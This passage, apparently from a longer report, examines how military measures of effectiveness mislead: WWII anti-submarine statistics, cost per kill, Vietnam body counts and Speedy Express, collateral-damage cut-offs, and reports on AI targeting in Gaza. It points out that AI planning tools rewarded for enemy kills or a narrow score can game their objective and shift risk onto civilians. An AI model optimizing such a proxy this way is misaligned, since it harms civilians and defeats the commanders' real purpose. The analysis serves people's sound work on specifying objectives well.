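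This is specification gaming, described decades before AI researchers named it. Hitch's advice is compatible with real constraints, such as the ban on using the neutral strait in the earlier convoy example, which would hold whatever measure the navy chose. A ban on staying in harbour, however, is needed only because the measure omits the reason for sailing. If developers keep adding prohibitions to a planning tool after each strange result, the tool probably has the wrong objective.

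McKean adds that a unit tends to overlook costs and gains that fall on others. The real cost of using a resource is what it could have achieved in its best alternative use, and a unit often doesn't know what that is. Suppose two commands each have an AI agent that finds the fastest way to strike a list of targets, and both plans need the same refuelling aircraft. Each agent ignores what the aircraft could do for the other command and picks the plan that scores best on its own measure. Someone above both commands has to decide what an hour of refuelling is worth, or the aircraft will go to whichever command asks first.

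Delegation can still work well if the lower level bears the right costs. McKean gives the example of soldiers who buy their clothing from an allowance and so take care of it, much as the Defense Department would want. If they had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, they might well make choices the department would not want.

### How far up to look

One practical rule is to judge a thing by what it contributes to the next larger system it is part of. *The Measurement of Effectiveness*, a US Army pamphlet by Anderson, McBryde and colleagues (1973), applies this rule to night-vision devices. Suppose two devices each detect 90 percent of the targets presented to them, but a unit detects 75 percent of its targets with the first and only 50 percent with the second. The first is more useful, even though both score the same when tested on their own. The reason could be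 weight, field of view or how quickly a tired soldier can switch the device on, none of which matters when a tester puts the target in front of the lens.

A higher-level measure can make different tasks comparable, as it did for British anti-submarine flying in the second half of 1942. Aircraft could escort convoys, bomb the U-boats' bases, or patrol the Bay of Biscay, which most U-boats crossed on their way to the Atlantic. Each task had its own natural measure, such as submarines sunk or damage to docks. Morse and Kimball converted all these measures to merchant ships saved per hundred sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft).

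| Use of the aircraft | Merchant ships saved per 100 sorties |
|---|---|
| Escorting only convoys under threat | about 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys all the time | about 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

About 1,100 sorties against the U-boat bases did enough damage to reduce German time at sea by an estimated 15 U-boat months. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved about 12 ships, or roughly one per hundred sorties. The raids sank no submarines in port, so an analyst who counted only submarines sunk would have valued the raids at zero.

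The two figures for escorts differ by a factor of ten because convoys were under attack or threat only about a tenth of the time. The higher figure would apply only if commanders knew which convoys were in danger. Even then, only a limited number of convoys would need protection, so a tool that sent every aircraft to the task with the best average would soon send more than those convoys could use. Morse and Kimball suggested covering threatened convoys first and sending part of any larger force to the Bay. They noted that some bombers could be diverted from other missions to raid the bases but couldn't do the other two jobs. They also noted that all these figures changed as the war went on.

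Success is usually harder to measure at a higher level. Harrison (1966), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Concept of Effectiveness*, therefore suggests balancing ease of measurement against the risk of sub-optimization. One of Harrison's examples is a warhead whose stated mission is to produce a certain blast pressure. Achieving 80 percent of the pressure doesn't guarantee 80 percent of the damage, so an engineer who reports the warhead as 80 percent effective may have redefined its mission by accident.

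*Measures of Effectiveness in Systems Analysis and Human Factors* (Erickson, 1986) lists seven levels of analysis, from a single component and its operator up to the employment of many systems by a whole force. With so many levels, the contribution of any one part is hard to see at the top. The effect of the merchant-ship guns, for example, would probably not have shown in total imports to Britain, because so many other things affected imports. Ship survival reflected the guns' purpose and was measured at a low enough level to show their effect.

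### Cost per kill, and an analyst's own mistakes

Defence planners have often compared weapons by their cost per enemy aircraft or missile destroyed. Walsh (1957), in *Inadequacy of Cost Per “Kill” as Measure of Effectiveness*, tested this measure with a simplified mathematical model of an attack. The measure seems suitable in many situations if the parts of the defence don't affect one another. If they do, it can mislead unless the analyst calculates it for the defence as a whole, and Walsh's analysis indicates that such cases are common.

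Suppose a city has $15 million of fighters, which shoot down 5 bombers in a raid, and $20 million of missile batteries, which shoot down 20. The fighters cost $3 million per kill and the batteries $1 million, so a planner who compares cost per kill sells the fighters and spends all $35 million on batteries. But the fighters had been breaking up the bombers' formations before the bombers reached the missiles. Against intact formations, $20 million of batteries shoot down only 8 bombers, and $35 million of them perhaps 14, compared with 25 for the original mix of fighters and batteries.

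The same was true of the merchant-ship guns, since most of their value came from something other than kills. This is also a reason to be cautious about the exchange ratios (enemy losses per friendly loss) that US forces tracked in Vietnam. *Critique of Air Defense Measures of Effectiveness*, an article from the early 1960s, checked various measures of air defence effectiveness against whether the defence accomplished its mission, and found cases where using a convenient measure had led to wrong conclusions.

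*How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis* (Raisbeck, 1979) collects cases, most of them Raisbeck's own, in which a badly chosen measure led the analyst into error. Raisbeck concluded that analysts more often put too little effort into choosing measures than too much, and that it is usually worth taking time from the rest of a study to choose them better. This is one practitioner's experience, not a survey, but people seldom exaggerate their own mistakes in print. It also agrees with Hitch's impression that results were far more sensitive to the criterion than to the choice of mathematical model, which analysts debated most.

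AI should make that advice easier to follow. If software can build the scenario and run the model in an afternoon, a staff that used to spend weeks on those steps will have time to argue about which measure to use, though it will be tempted to run more scenarios instead.

### One simulated war under several measures

By the 1970s analysts could simulate a whole air and ground war on a computer but still did not know which measure to judge the results by. *Measures of Effectiveness and the TALLY* (Dadant, 1973) describes two linked RAND models. TALLY simulated the air war, with up to 100 airbases and 20 types of aircraft on each side, while TOTEM simulated the ground war. An operator divided each side's sorties among tasks such as attacking airbases, disrupting enemy movement, supporting troops in close combat and air defence. Ground-attack sorties from TALLY fed into TOTEM, and if troops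 overran an airbase in TOTEM, it was also lost in TALLY. Dadant compared several measures of effectiveness on examples from the models and concluded that choosing among them still depended on "judgment and taste".

An invented war of this kind, with two ways of using the same aircraft, shows how the choice can decide the result.

| Measure | Mostly airbase attack | Mostly close support | Preferred plan |
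|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy aircraft destroyed by day 10 | 200 | 80 | Airbase attack |
| Enemy vehicles destroyed by day 10 | 300 | 900 | Close support |
| Ground lost by day 10 | 40 km | 25 km | Close support |
| Ground lost by day 30 | 60 km | 90 km | Airbase attack |

Attacking the airbases here loses ground early on but helps later, because fewer enemy aircraft are left to attack friendly troops. The last two rows differ only in the date. An analyst who stops the simulation on day 10 to save computing time has therefore chosen between the plans, probably without meaning to. A commander who expects reinforcements on day 12 might reasonably prefer close support, but one who expects a long war might not.

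The model also limits which measures are available. TOTEM calculated how many vehicles air attacks destroyed, which Dadant presents as a difference from other models. Users of a model without that output would have had to judge air support by something else, such as sorties flown or bombs dropped. In a letter reprinted in Anderson and colleagues' pamphlet, a general therefore told Army analysts to select their measures before building or running a model. Staffs that buy a finished AI tool can't select measures before it is built, but they can write down the ones they want before the vendor demonstrates it.

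### Why the wartime successes came more easily

Morse and Kimball explain that operations research did best at first where operations were numerous, simple and alike, because statistical analysis needs many reports of roughly similar operations. Anti-submarine patrols, with thousands of flying hours each month, fitted that description. Big land battles and fleet actions were too few and too complicated. "Strategy and tactics in the large will always be an art", they wrote, though they expected analysis to help.

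A campaign planner faces the harder kind of problem, because a command may fight only one campaign in a decade, against an enemy it has never fought before. Simulated campaigns can't make up for the lack of real ones because, as with the Navy's simulations, more runs don't correct a wrong input.

Wartime analysts also learned quickly whether they were right. When commanders moved some of the inshore flying farther out, the submarines there became warier and contacts per hour soon fell, though the outer zone still yielded about three times as many as the inner one. The analysts could see this and adjust. They could also test predictions, as they did with larger convoys, before making a change standard practice. If an AI tool recommends a campaign plan and the war goes badly, it may take months to find out, and nobody can test whether another plan would have worked better in the same war.

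The improvements were often large as well. Morse and Kimball looked for gains of a factor of three or more, for which one significant figure was accurate enough. In two of the regions they studied, the search for submarines was about a tenth as effective as it could be in theory. A crude measure is good enough to find a problem that size, but not to choose between two plans that win 81 and 80 percent of simulated wars. A search over many plans tends to end with comparisons that close.

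Finally, the people using the results in 1942 agreed on the purpose, which was to get merchant ships to Britain. Morse and Kimball left politics, morale and tradition to the commander, but these had little bearing on depth-charge settings or the size of a convoy. In planning a campaign they are most of the problem, and allies or even members of one government may disagree about them.

Parts of an AI planning system meet the wartime conditions. The software finds vehicles in imagery, routes supply trucks and predicts engine failures many times a day, and somebody soon learns whether it was right. Staffs can measure these tools much as Morse and Kimball would have. The risk is that good results on these tasks will lend credibility to the same system's campaign recommendations, which nobody has tested in that way.

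### Questions to ask of a proposed measure

Anderson and colleagues list five tests for a measure. It should address an objective of the system, give the same value in the same circumstances, correctly predict results, fit the level of the decision, and be as quantitative as possible. The last test is the one to relax first, because the general warns in his letter in the same pamphlet that factors nobody can measure may greatly outweigh the chosen measures.

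More specific questions help in assessing a particular proposal. For example, Maven already estimates the time from detecting a target to striking it when it ranks weapons for its users, and a command might want to adopt the average time as its measure of effectiveness.

- **Can the score improve while the purpose suffers?** Yes, because the quickest way to save time may be to check the target less carefully.
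- **What would it show one level up?** Faster strikes help if the targets would otherwise escape. Against a bridge, an hour saved is worth very little.
- **Which cases does it leave out?** An average over completed strikes omits every target that an officer rightly rejected.
- **Who else pays for a good score?** Armed aircraft have to wait in the air near possible targets, and another command may need them or their fuel.
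- **What is the silliest plan that would score well?** The force could strike only targets close to its own airfields.
- **How might the enemy respond?** It could put out decoys that are easy to find, and the average would improve with each one the force destroyed.
- **Would another reasonable measure reverse the ranking?** If plans that strike fastest also destroy the fewest mobile launchers, the commander should see both figures before choosing.
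- **When would anyone notice that the measure was wrong?** The command will know its average by the evening, but it may take weeks to learn whether the enemy is firing fewer missiles, so somebody has to be responsible for finding out.

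## Counting casualties and enemy losses

Armies measure progress by enemy losses more readily than by almost anything else. A unit can report them the same evening, everyone understands them, and killing enemy soldiers is clearly related to winning. In *No Sure Victory*, a history of how the US Army measured progress in Vietnam, Daddis (2009) points out that commanders in Normandy in 1944 could also judge progress by the ground they had taken. Vietnam had no front lines, and holding a hill was no longer much evidence of progress, so commanders there relied far more on the count of enemy dead.

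Theory also favours losses as a measure. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of combat, now known as Lanchester's square law. Suppose Blue has B soldiers, Red has R, and every soldier can fire at any enemy. Each side then loses soldiers in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

Blue's losses per hour = r × R

Red's losses per hour = b × B

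Here r and b are the numbers of enemies that one Red and one Blue soldier, respectively, put out of action per hour. It follows that b × B² − r × R² stays constant during the battle. If that quantity is positive and both sides fight to the end, Blue wins. When 1,000 soldiers fight 700 equally good ones to the end, the larger force wins with √(1,000² − 700²), or about 714, soldiers left, so it loses about 286. Because the law uses the square of each force's size, a force outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to break even.

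This is a reasonable sketch of some battles, but in it only losses can decide the outcome, and nobody retreats, receives reinforcements or makes peace. Armies have trained with similar assumptions. Lawrence (2009), in *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios*, quotes a 1958 US Army exercise manual that set casualties in inverse ratio to combat power, so a force with twice its opponent's combat power took half the losses. An officer trained under that rule would have seen superior firepower produce a good exchange ratio every time, because the rule guaranteed it. A planning tool that tests its plans in a simulator built on such rules will learn the same relationship, especially if its reward, like COA-GPT's, gives points for each enemy unit destroyed.

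### The crossover point

In February 1966 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, a list of goals for the year. Daddis reports that they included a 10 percent rise in the population living in secure areas, 20 percent more usable roads and railways, and the destruction of 30 percent more enemy bases. The last goal, and the only one on the list that required a count of the dead, was to kill enemy troops as fast as the enemy could field new ones. Reaching this "crossover point" became the main military goal for the next two years.

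Westmoreland argued that the enemy's large regular units had to be driven off before anyone could deal with the guerrillas and their political agents. He compared the guerrillas and agents to termites eating away at a house, and the regular units to "bully boys" waiting outside with crowbars. An Army study in March 1966 concluded instead that the war had to be won in the villages. Marine generals agreed, and one of them warned that killing guerrillas could do more harm than good if it devastated friendly areas. Westmoreland answered that the Marines' approach needed too many troops and left the enemy's large units free to strike. Daddis accepts that the body count was probably an appropriate measure for brigades fighting North Vietnamese regulars.

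The crossover point is very sensitive to error because it depends on the difference between two large and uncertain numbers. Suppose the enemy has 200,000 troops and can replace 8,000 a month, and the US command reports killing 10,000 a month. By these figures, the enemy shrinks by 2,000 a month, to 176,000 after a year. In 1967, however, the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office estimated that the number of enemy killed was 34 percent below the command's figure. If the same discount applies in this example, the enemy actually loses 6,600 a month and grows to 216,800 after a year, while the command believes it has passed the crossover point.

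The enemy also had some control over both numbers. Hanoi could send more men south, and its forces could avoid battle when their losses got too high. Lanchester's equations don't account for an opponent's choice of when to fight, yet one Army report found that the enemy had started 88 percent of the fighting.

### How the count grew on its way up

The trouble began with the definition of a confirmed kill. In 1966 the command defined it as one based on an actual count of bodies, either of "males of fighting age" or of others, male or female, known to have carried arms. Read literally, this allowed a unit to count any dead man of fighting age as an enemy soldier, even an unarmed 25-year-old farmer.

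The rule excluded probable kills, but Daddis describes how estimates entered the count anyway. Artillery and napalm often left bodies that nobody could count, and units sometimes counted canteens instead. Soldiers rarely marked the dead, so the same body could be counted twice. Late in 1965, headquarters demanded a figure from Major Charles Beckwith, whose besieged camp had just been relieved. Beckwith refused to give one until his men had looked outside the wire. By the time he reported 40 enemy casualties, Saigon had announced a number five times as large.

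Nobody had much reason to correct such errors. The Systems Analysis office observed that padded claims kept everyone happy and carried no penalty, while a low claim could lead to sharp questions about American losses. Officers usually had a year or less in Vietnam to make a reputation, and work in the villages produced few results they could show in that time. In October 1966 McNamara visited one division and said he was displeased that its body count was lower than another division's.

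The 25th Infantry Division even wrote an objective function. In its "Best of the Pack" contest, a platoon received 10 points for each "possible body count", 100 for each captured crew-served weapon, and 200 for each captured tactical radio. It lost 500 points for each American killed, so fifty possible bodies cancelled out one dead American. Daddis lists no deduction for killing a civilian. The contest awarded points for possible kills even though the command's own rule didn't allow units to report probable ones.

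It is still uncertain how far off the totals were. Most of the generals who answered a survey after the war thought the body counts were inflated, but several detailed studies concluded that the counts were probably too low. The Systems Analysis office's estimate for 1966 was 29 percent below the command's, but the office couldn't tell how much of the gap came from double-counting, lying or counting dead civilians as enemy, each of which would need a different remedy.

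### The 9th Infantry Division

The 9th Infantry Division, which fought in the densely populated Mekong Delta south of Saigon, took measurement further than any other division. Major General Julian Ewell commanded it from February 1968 to April 1969, and Colonel Ira Hunt served as his chief of staff and as a brigade commander. Both believed in using data to improve operations. Ewell judged units by their contacts with the enemy, and rated a division that made 25 a day as very good, 50 as outstanding and 75 as phenomenal. A contact was successful if the unit killed or wounded somebody or captured dropped supplies.

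Ewell and Hunt (1974), in *Sharpening the Combat Edge*, their account of these methods for the Army, report that analysis seemed to help produce "sizable increases in both overall performance and efficiency". In many cases, however, they could not determine which factors had made operations go so well, or whether good ideas or good execution mattered more. Some of the work was unrelated to body counts. HistoryNet's *Praising ‘Unparalled’ Pioneers of Tactical Innovation*, a favourable review of Hunt's 2010 book, describes measures against immersion foot, which soldiers got from operating in standing water, and a programme to reduce losses from booby traps.

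In its best-known operation, Speedy Express, which ran from December 1968 through May 1969, the division reported killing 10,899 enemy. Daddis gives 242 American dead and a ratio of 40.8 enemy killed for each American, although that ratio fits the 267 American dead reported by Type Investigations (2008). The historical US average was about 10 to 1. According to a book excerpt on Bookmate, the ratio rose from 24 to 1 in the first month to 68 to 1 in March and 134 to 1 in April, though Type Investigations gives 76 to 1 for March. By April the division accounted for a third of all enemy dead reported by the eight US divisions the Pentagon was tracking.

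Over the same six months the division captured 748 weapons, one for every 14 or 15 reported dead. To explain the gap, the command said that helicopters had made many of the kills, often at night, and that troops had moved too fast to search thoroughly. It added that guerrillas could drop their rifles into canals and flooded fields, and that many of them had no personal weapon.

Some of this is plausible, but it can't easily account for so large a gap. An anonymous soldier who wrote to the Army's leaders as "Concerned Sergeant" said that units claimed to have lost weapons in canals and fields even where these were dry. Major Edwin Deagle, who served in the division, found that one of its ten infantry battalions had captured 40 percent of the weapons the division took. If that share held during Speedy Express, this battalion captured about 300 weapons and the other nine about 50 each. The other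 battalions may have fought in different terrain or relied more on helicopters, but someone should have asked why the difference was so large.

A low weapons ratio alone can't show whether units invented bodies or killed unarmed people, but hospital records can help. Buckley (1972), in *Pacification's Deadly Price*, reported that the civilian hospital in Ben Tre, a provincial capital, treated 1,882 people for war wounds during the operation, 451 of them wounded by Viet Cong fire and 1,431 by American or allied fire. In March, when the division claimed a record body count, the figures were 25 from Viet Cong fire and 343 from American or allied fire. An American official with long experience in the delta told Buckley that at least 5,000 of the dead were probably civilians. This was one person's estimate, but the Army's inspector general came to a similar view in 1972, reporting a fairly solid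 case that civilian casualties "may have amounted to several thousand" (quoted by HistoryNet).

Hunt disputed this in a 2006 interview quoted by Type Investigations. He called civilian deaths "anathema", claimed that the division did not fire artillery near villages, and said he could not believe that soldiers would shoot innocent people just to raise a body count. In their 1974 book, Ewell and Hunt had already denied being obsessed with the count and had written that their methods ended up "unbrutalizing" the war.

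The testimony of other officers in the division weakens this defence. Robert Gard, who commanded its artillery, said he never heard of any restriction on firing in or near villages. Deagle recalled warning Ewell that the pressure on artillery units would kill many civilians. Both men had quarrelled with Ewell over policy, so their accounts call for some caution, but they agree with the sergeant's letters, which the Army had filed away. Reviewers disagree about how well Hunt's 2010 book answers the charge. HistoryNet credits it with addressing weapons recovery and harm to civilians directly. In SpeedReaders' *The 9th Infantry Division in Vietnam*, a veteran of one of the division's reconnaissance companies says the book does not explain the weapons gap, and recalls reading reports that credited his team with kills it had never claimed. That review and Truthdig's *Mortal Sins of Omission* point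 out that the book never mentions Speedy Express.

### False data, changed behaviour and a wrong theory

In an internal Army review of the sergeant's first letter, an officer who had served in Vietnam found that when leave and decorations were tied to body counts, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every Vietnamese casualty as an enemy one, would seem "practically irresistible". The incentive could lead soldiers not only to falsify the data by reporting a dead farmer as a guerrilla, but also to shoot a farmer in order to have something to report. Both effects stemmed from a theory of victory in which the enemy would give up or collapse once enough of its soldiers had died.

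Even if an honest and accurate observer had counted the dead at every fight, Ewell's division might well have looked like one of the best in the Army. If 5,000 of the 10,899 dead were civilians, the division would have reported about 5,900 enemy killed for 267 Americans, a ratio of 22 to 1, which is still more than twice the historical average.

An honest count would have eased the pressure on behaviour somewhat, because killing a farmer would no longer have raised a unit's total, but it would not have lowered the total either. Daddis reports that the division's infantry commanders had to carry cards showing their body count for the month. They would still have carried them, and the division could still have threatened to leave units in the field until they had killed enough people. The sergeant described helicopter crews hovering over people in the fields until they ran, then shooting them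 because they ran. A crew that shot ten people this way might have received credit for only two under an honest count, but it would have received none for flying on.

Accurate counts would not have made the theory of victory sound. In late 1966 McNamara argued that even if the attrition figures were right, the command seemed increasingly unlikely to break the enemy's morale. The count for the first half of that year reached 57,000, but in June the share of the population living in secure areas rose by only 0.1 percentage points. A correct count can also make a unit look worse than it is. Colonel Donald Siebert, who also commanded a brigade in the 9th Division, worried that his low numbers meant his troops were too cautious. After a thorough review, he concluded that they were providing local security as ordered and that the enemy was avoiding them.

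The results of Speedy Express don't settle whether the theory was wrong. Buckley reported that Viet Cong control of Kien Hoa, the province where most of the operation took place, fell from 45 to 24 percent, and that the government claimed to have pacified some 120,000 people. Daddis cites the Hamlet Evaluation System, the US scheme for rating village security, which still showed fewer than half of the province's hamlets under government control at the end of 1969. Both figures can be true if much of the province was contested. Some of the gain also came from emptying the countryside. One elder told Buckley that his village had 5,000 people before 1969 and none in 1970.

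The measure also stayed in use after the policy behind it changed. In August 1969 Washington gave the command a new mission that no longer included defeating the enemy, but the progress briefings did not change. That year's campaign plan still aimed to inflict more losses than the enemy could replace. Frohnhoefer, an Army major, argues that US forces consistently followed a strategy of attrition under both Westmoreland and his successor, General Creighton Abrams. A planning tool could have a similar problem if staff rewrite the mission text and nobody checks whether the tool still ranks plans by a loss ratio.

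### Friendly casualties

A commander whose objective counts only enemy losses has no reason to stop an attack. In May 1969 the 101st Airborne Division attacked a mountain near the Laotian border for about ten days, in a battle the troops named Hamburger Hill. Fifty-six Americans died and 420 were wounded. The division commander, Melvin Zais, pointed to more than 600 enemy dead and said his mission was to destroy enemy forces wherever he found them. The exchange ratio was nearly 11 to 1, slightly better than the historical average, so the battle was a success by the usual measure. US forces then abandoned the hill, and the outcry at home made it harder for the administration to keep fighting. Zais had met his objective, but nobody had told him how many American deaths were acceptable in taking the hill.

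Abrams was already under orders to keep American losses down. Dividing enemy dead by American dead rewards a unit for protecting its own soldiers, but the ratio swings widely when American losses are small. A unit that kills 100 enemy soldiers and loses one of its own scores 100, and a second American death cuts the score to 50. The ratio also leaves out civilian deaths, except when a unit counts them as enemy dead.

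In an invented example, a company takes fire from a village and can either search it on foot or call in artillery. The score is the number of enemy dead minus ten times the number of American dead.

| Plan | Americans killed | Fighters killed | Civilians killed | Score with an honest count | Score if half the civilians count as enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on foot | 2 | 8 | 2 | −12 | −11 |
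| Artillery | 0 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 16 |

Artillery wins even with an honest count. If American lives had no weight in the score, the search would win by eight to six, but artillery wins once an American life is worth more than one dead fighter. Artillery's lead grows as the commander places more value on the soldiers' lives, because shelling the village shifts the risk from them to the villagers, whose deaths the formula doesn't count.

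Soldiers in the delta shifted the risk this way. The sergeant wrote that troops would call in artillery, gunships or airstrikes after only a few shots from a village or a nearby tree line, and often without being shot at. Booby traps were the main danger to the infantry in his battalion, and he described soldiers forcing detained civilians to walk ahead of a patrol to set off the traps. Village elders separately told Buckley and a colleague that 30 civilians had died this way.

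Software could less visibly shift risk from aircrews to people on the ground. A tool that ranks air strikes by the danger to aircrews will tend to recommend bombing from high altitude, even where a lower pass would let the crew tell an army truck from a tractor. Commanders have good reasons to protect aircrews, so the objective shouldn't simply give less weight to aircrews' lives. It also needs to include the danger to people on the ground.

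### What to specify

Before a tool uses enemy losses, the staff should write down who counts as an enemy loss and what evidence is enough. A weapon found with the body or an observed attack might be enough, but age, sex, clothing or running away should not be. Everyone else should be recorded separately as unidentified dead, and the tool must not add them to enemy losses. Estimates from the air should also be kept separate, because in Vietnam estimates were reported as counts as they moved up the chain of command. American and civilian deaths should each be listed separately too, because a single ratio doesn't show how many people died.

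The count also needs a check from an independent source. Captured weapons and hospital admissions both worked well as warnings in the delta. The staff should decide beforehand what range it expects and which result will start an inquiry. The SpeedReaders reviewer, allowing for weapons lost in the mud, would have expected three weapons for every four dead. Even someone who reasonably expected far fewer could find one weapon for every fourteen dead alarming. The check must not count toward a unit's score, because units that earn points for weapons can dig up old caches or plant rifles on bodies. People outside the unit should collect the figures and, as Deagle did, compare similar units with one another.

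Before using losses to rank plans, the staff should also write out how those losses are supposed to achieve the operation's purpose. If the argument is attrition, the staff needs an estimate of how fast the enemy can replace its troops, error ranges for both the loss and replacement rates, and a date for checking whether the enemy has actually become weaker. If the ranges overlap, as they probably did in 1967, the staff can't claim to have reached a crossover point.

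Nobody should earn a promotion, a decoration or leave for the body count alone. Ewell received a third star and command of the largest US combat force in Vietnam in April 1969, while Operation Speedy Express was still running, and other officers could conclude that high counts led to promotion. Rewarding a model for simulated kills during training, or having it search for the plan that produces the most, is the software equivalent. A tool can show officers the expected enemy losses for each plan, but it shouldn't optimize for them unless its objective also accounts for the purpose of the operation and the deaths of civilians and friendly soldiers.

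## Limiting harm to civilians

The scoring formulas of the Vietnam War left out dead civilians or, worse, counted them as enemy losses. The US military has since developed collateral damage estimation, a procedure that predicts civilian harm before a strike. A planning tool can take this estimate as an input as easily as it takes fuel or distance. Deciding how the tool should use the estimate is harder. The tool could trade expected deaths against military gains, reject every plan above a limit, or send the plan to a person.

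### Estimating deaths before a strike

*U.S. Military Works to Avoid Civilian Deaths, Collateral Damage* (Rhem, 2003), an official account from just before the invasion of Iraq, divides collateral damage into deaths and injuries among noncombatants and damage to property. To estimate collateral damage, planners mark out the area around the aim point where blast and fragments could do harm, then look for homes, schools, hospitals and similar buildings inside it. If they find any, they try a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another direction of attack. If people would still be at risk, planners estimate casualties from the floor area affected, the usual number of people in that kind of building at that hour, and the share of those people the weapon would hurt.

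Suppose a bomb would affect 3,000 square metres of an apartment block. At night the block holds 4 people per 100 square metres, so 120 people are in the affected area. If the bomb kills or injures a quarter of them, the estimate is 30 casualties. At midday, when most residents are out, the density might be 1.5 and the estimate about 11. But if families have taken in relatives who fled another district, doubling the number of people in the block, the night estimate should be 60. The table of densities would not include this change.

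The procedure gives planners a reason to look for a less harmful way to hit the same target. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) describes officers attacking at night when some buildings are emptier, choosing bombs that throw fewer fragments, and steering laser-guided bombs away when civilians come too close. A tool can't do any of this if it receives only the final estimate and not the alternatives.

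### The cut-off for higher approval

The US military has used these estimates to decide who may approve a strike. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) as the number of civilian casualties an operation can cause without approval from senior leaders or, in sensitive cases, the president.

Marc Garlasco, a former US defence intelligence analyst, described the threshold for expected civilian deaths in strikes on Saddam Hussein in 2003. "Our number was thirty," he said in an interview quoted in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*. Planners could go ahead if they expected up to 29 civilian deaths, but at 30 they had to ask the secretary of defense or the president. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives the same figure for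 Iraq and a later one for Afghanistan, both from a legal scholar's review of leaked documents and testimony.

| War | Cut-off | Who decides above it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Secretary of defense or president |
| Afghanistan, 2008, urban strikes | 35 | Up to the secretary of defense |
| Islamic State, strike at Hatra in Iraq | 0 | Senior commanders, or the president in sensitive cases |
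| Islamic State, some areas in 2016 | Up to 10 | White House for the riskiest missions |

The strike at Hatra exceeded its cut-off of zero. The 2016 figure varied with the time, the place and the value of the target. Drinkall points out that the thresholds depend on the theatre, the period and the mission, so the table isn't a history of how much Washington cared about civilians. The sources also use different units. Some count deaths and others count casualties, which can include the wounded, so a developer who copied "30" into a tool would have to choose between them.

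The cut-off may also have done little to restrain strikes. Business Insider cites the journalist Andrew Cockburn's finding that officials almost always approved strikes on high-value targets that could kill that many civilians. But some planners may have dropped or changed a strike to avoid seeking approval, and a record of approvals wouldn't show those cases. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed the numbers from its doctrine in 2018, and that officials and advocates later discussed whether to restore them.

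### What proportionality asks

The law of war sets no numerical cut-off for civilian harm. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts the principle of proportionality as binding. The rule compares the civilian harm and the military advantage that a commander expects before the attack, while a cut-off covers only the harm.

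Suppose two strikes would each kill about five civilians. One destroys a supply truck that will be alone on a desert road tomorrow, and the other destroys a launcher about to fire at a town. Both fall below a cut-off of 10 expected civilian deaths, although the first is very hard to justify. A third strike might kill 12 civilians but stop a missile that would kill hundreds, so it could be lawful even though it exceeds the cut-off. A plan below the cut-off isn't automatically legal, because the cut-off was only meant to determine who had to make that judgment.

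The treaty adds two other duties. Distinction means that forces may attack only military objectives, so a strike aimed at a hospital full of patients is prohibited whatever its military advantage. Precaution means taking all feasible steps to avoid or minimise civilian harm. If waiting six hours would cut expected deaths from nine to one with no military disadvantage, the commander should wait. But a tool that checks only whether expected deaths are under ten would rate both plans as equally acceptable.

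A limit on expected civilian deaths per strike also doesn't limit the total for a campaign. If a campaign hit 13,000 targets, about as many as US forces hit in Iran, with one expected civilian death each, the expected total would be 13,000 deaths, even though no strike came near a cut-off of ten. When an army had a few dozen prepared targets, somebody could keep the total in mind, but staff need to keep a running total when software proposes hundreds of targets a day.

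### Permitted deaths in Gaza

Harm to civilians is a large part of the argument over Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army used a system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. Intelligence officers told Abraham that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 to kill a senior commander.

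If those accounts are right, the army had reduced proportionality to a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for each militant rank. Such an allowance does not depend on what the militant was doing, whether the army could reach him later, or how many civilian deaths the army was already accepting to kill other militants. At 15 deaths each, a list of 10,000 junior militants would permit 150,000 civilian deaths. That total is not an estimate of how many people died, but it shows how an allowance meant for individual cases adds up when a machine produces cases in bulk. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, makes a related political argument, that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions.

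The army rejects this picture and says that highly trained people, not AI, make its targeting decisions. *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports this response to *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary on the subject. A second Jerusalem Post article is an interview about how the army uses AI to assess and reduce collateral damage.

The reply addresses only part of the charge. Even if a person approves every strike, software can decide which strikes that person reviews, and people set the permitted number of deaths in any case. AI may also have improved individual estimates of collateral damage, but this would do little to lower the total if the army permitted more deaths and struck far more often. The accounts of the permitted numbers come from anonymous officers, so they deserve some caution. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers*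 (2024) also describes the army's use of AI and surveillance tools to help choose targets and the timing of attacks as reported rather than confirmed.

Anyone who specifies an objective therefore needs to ask whether a human makes the decision, how many expected civilian deaths that person was told to accept, who chose that number, and whether anyone adds up the expected deaths across decisions.

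### Counts that are too low

An estimate of civilian deaths made before a strike is only as reliable as the records of earlier strikes used to check it. In the war against Islamic State, the US-led coalition acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths. Airwars, a monitoring group that collects local reports, news and social media posts, estimated at least 8,000. Some of the reports behind the higher figure are probably wrong, and the coalition had strike logs and video that Airwars lacked. But video from aircraft can't show people under a collapsed roof, and errors by local witnesses seem unlikely to explain most of a gap that large.

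Official figures on civilian casualties also arrive late. BuzzFeed News noted that after the report on the Hatra strike, the US government admitted to 14 more incidents that had caused civilian casualties. A model trained before those admissions would have learned from records that showed no civilian casualties in those incidents.

The share of deaths that the official count misses probably varies, which makes the error harder to correct. If the share were the same everywhere, a tool that trades deaths against other things would give civilians about a sixth of their intended weight, and a developer could multiply that weight by six. The invented averages below, for two kinds of strike, illustrate the variation.

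| Kind of strike | Official deaths per strike | Real deaths per strike |
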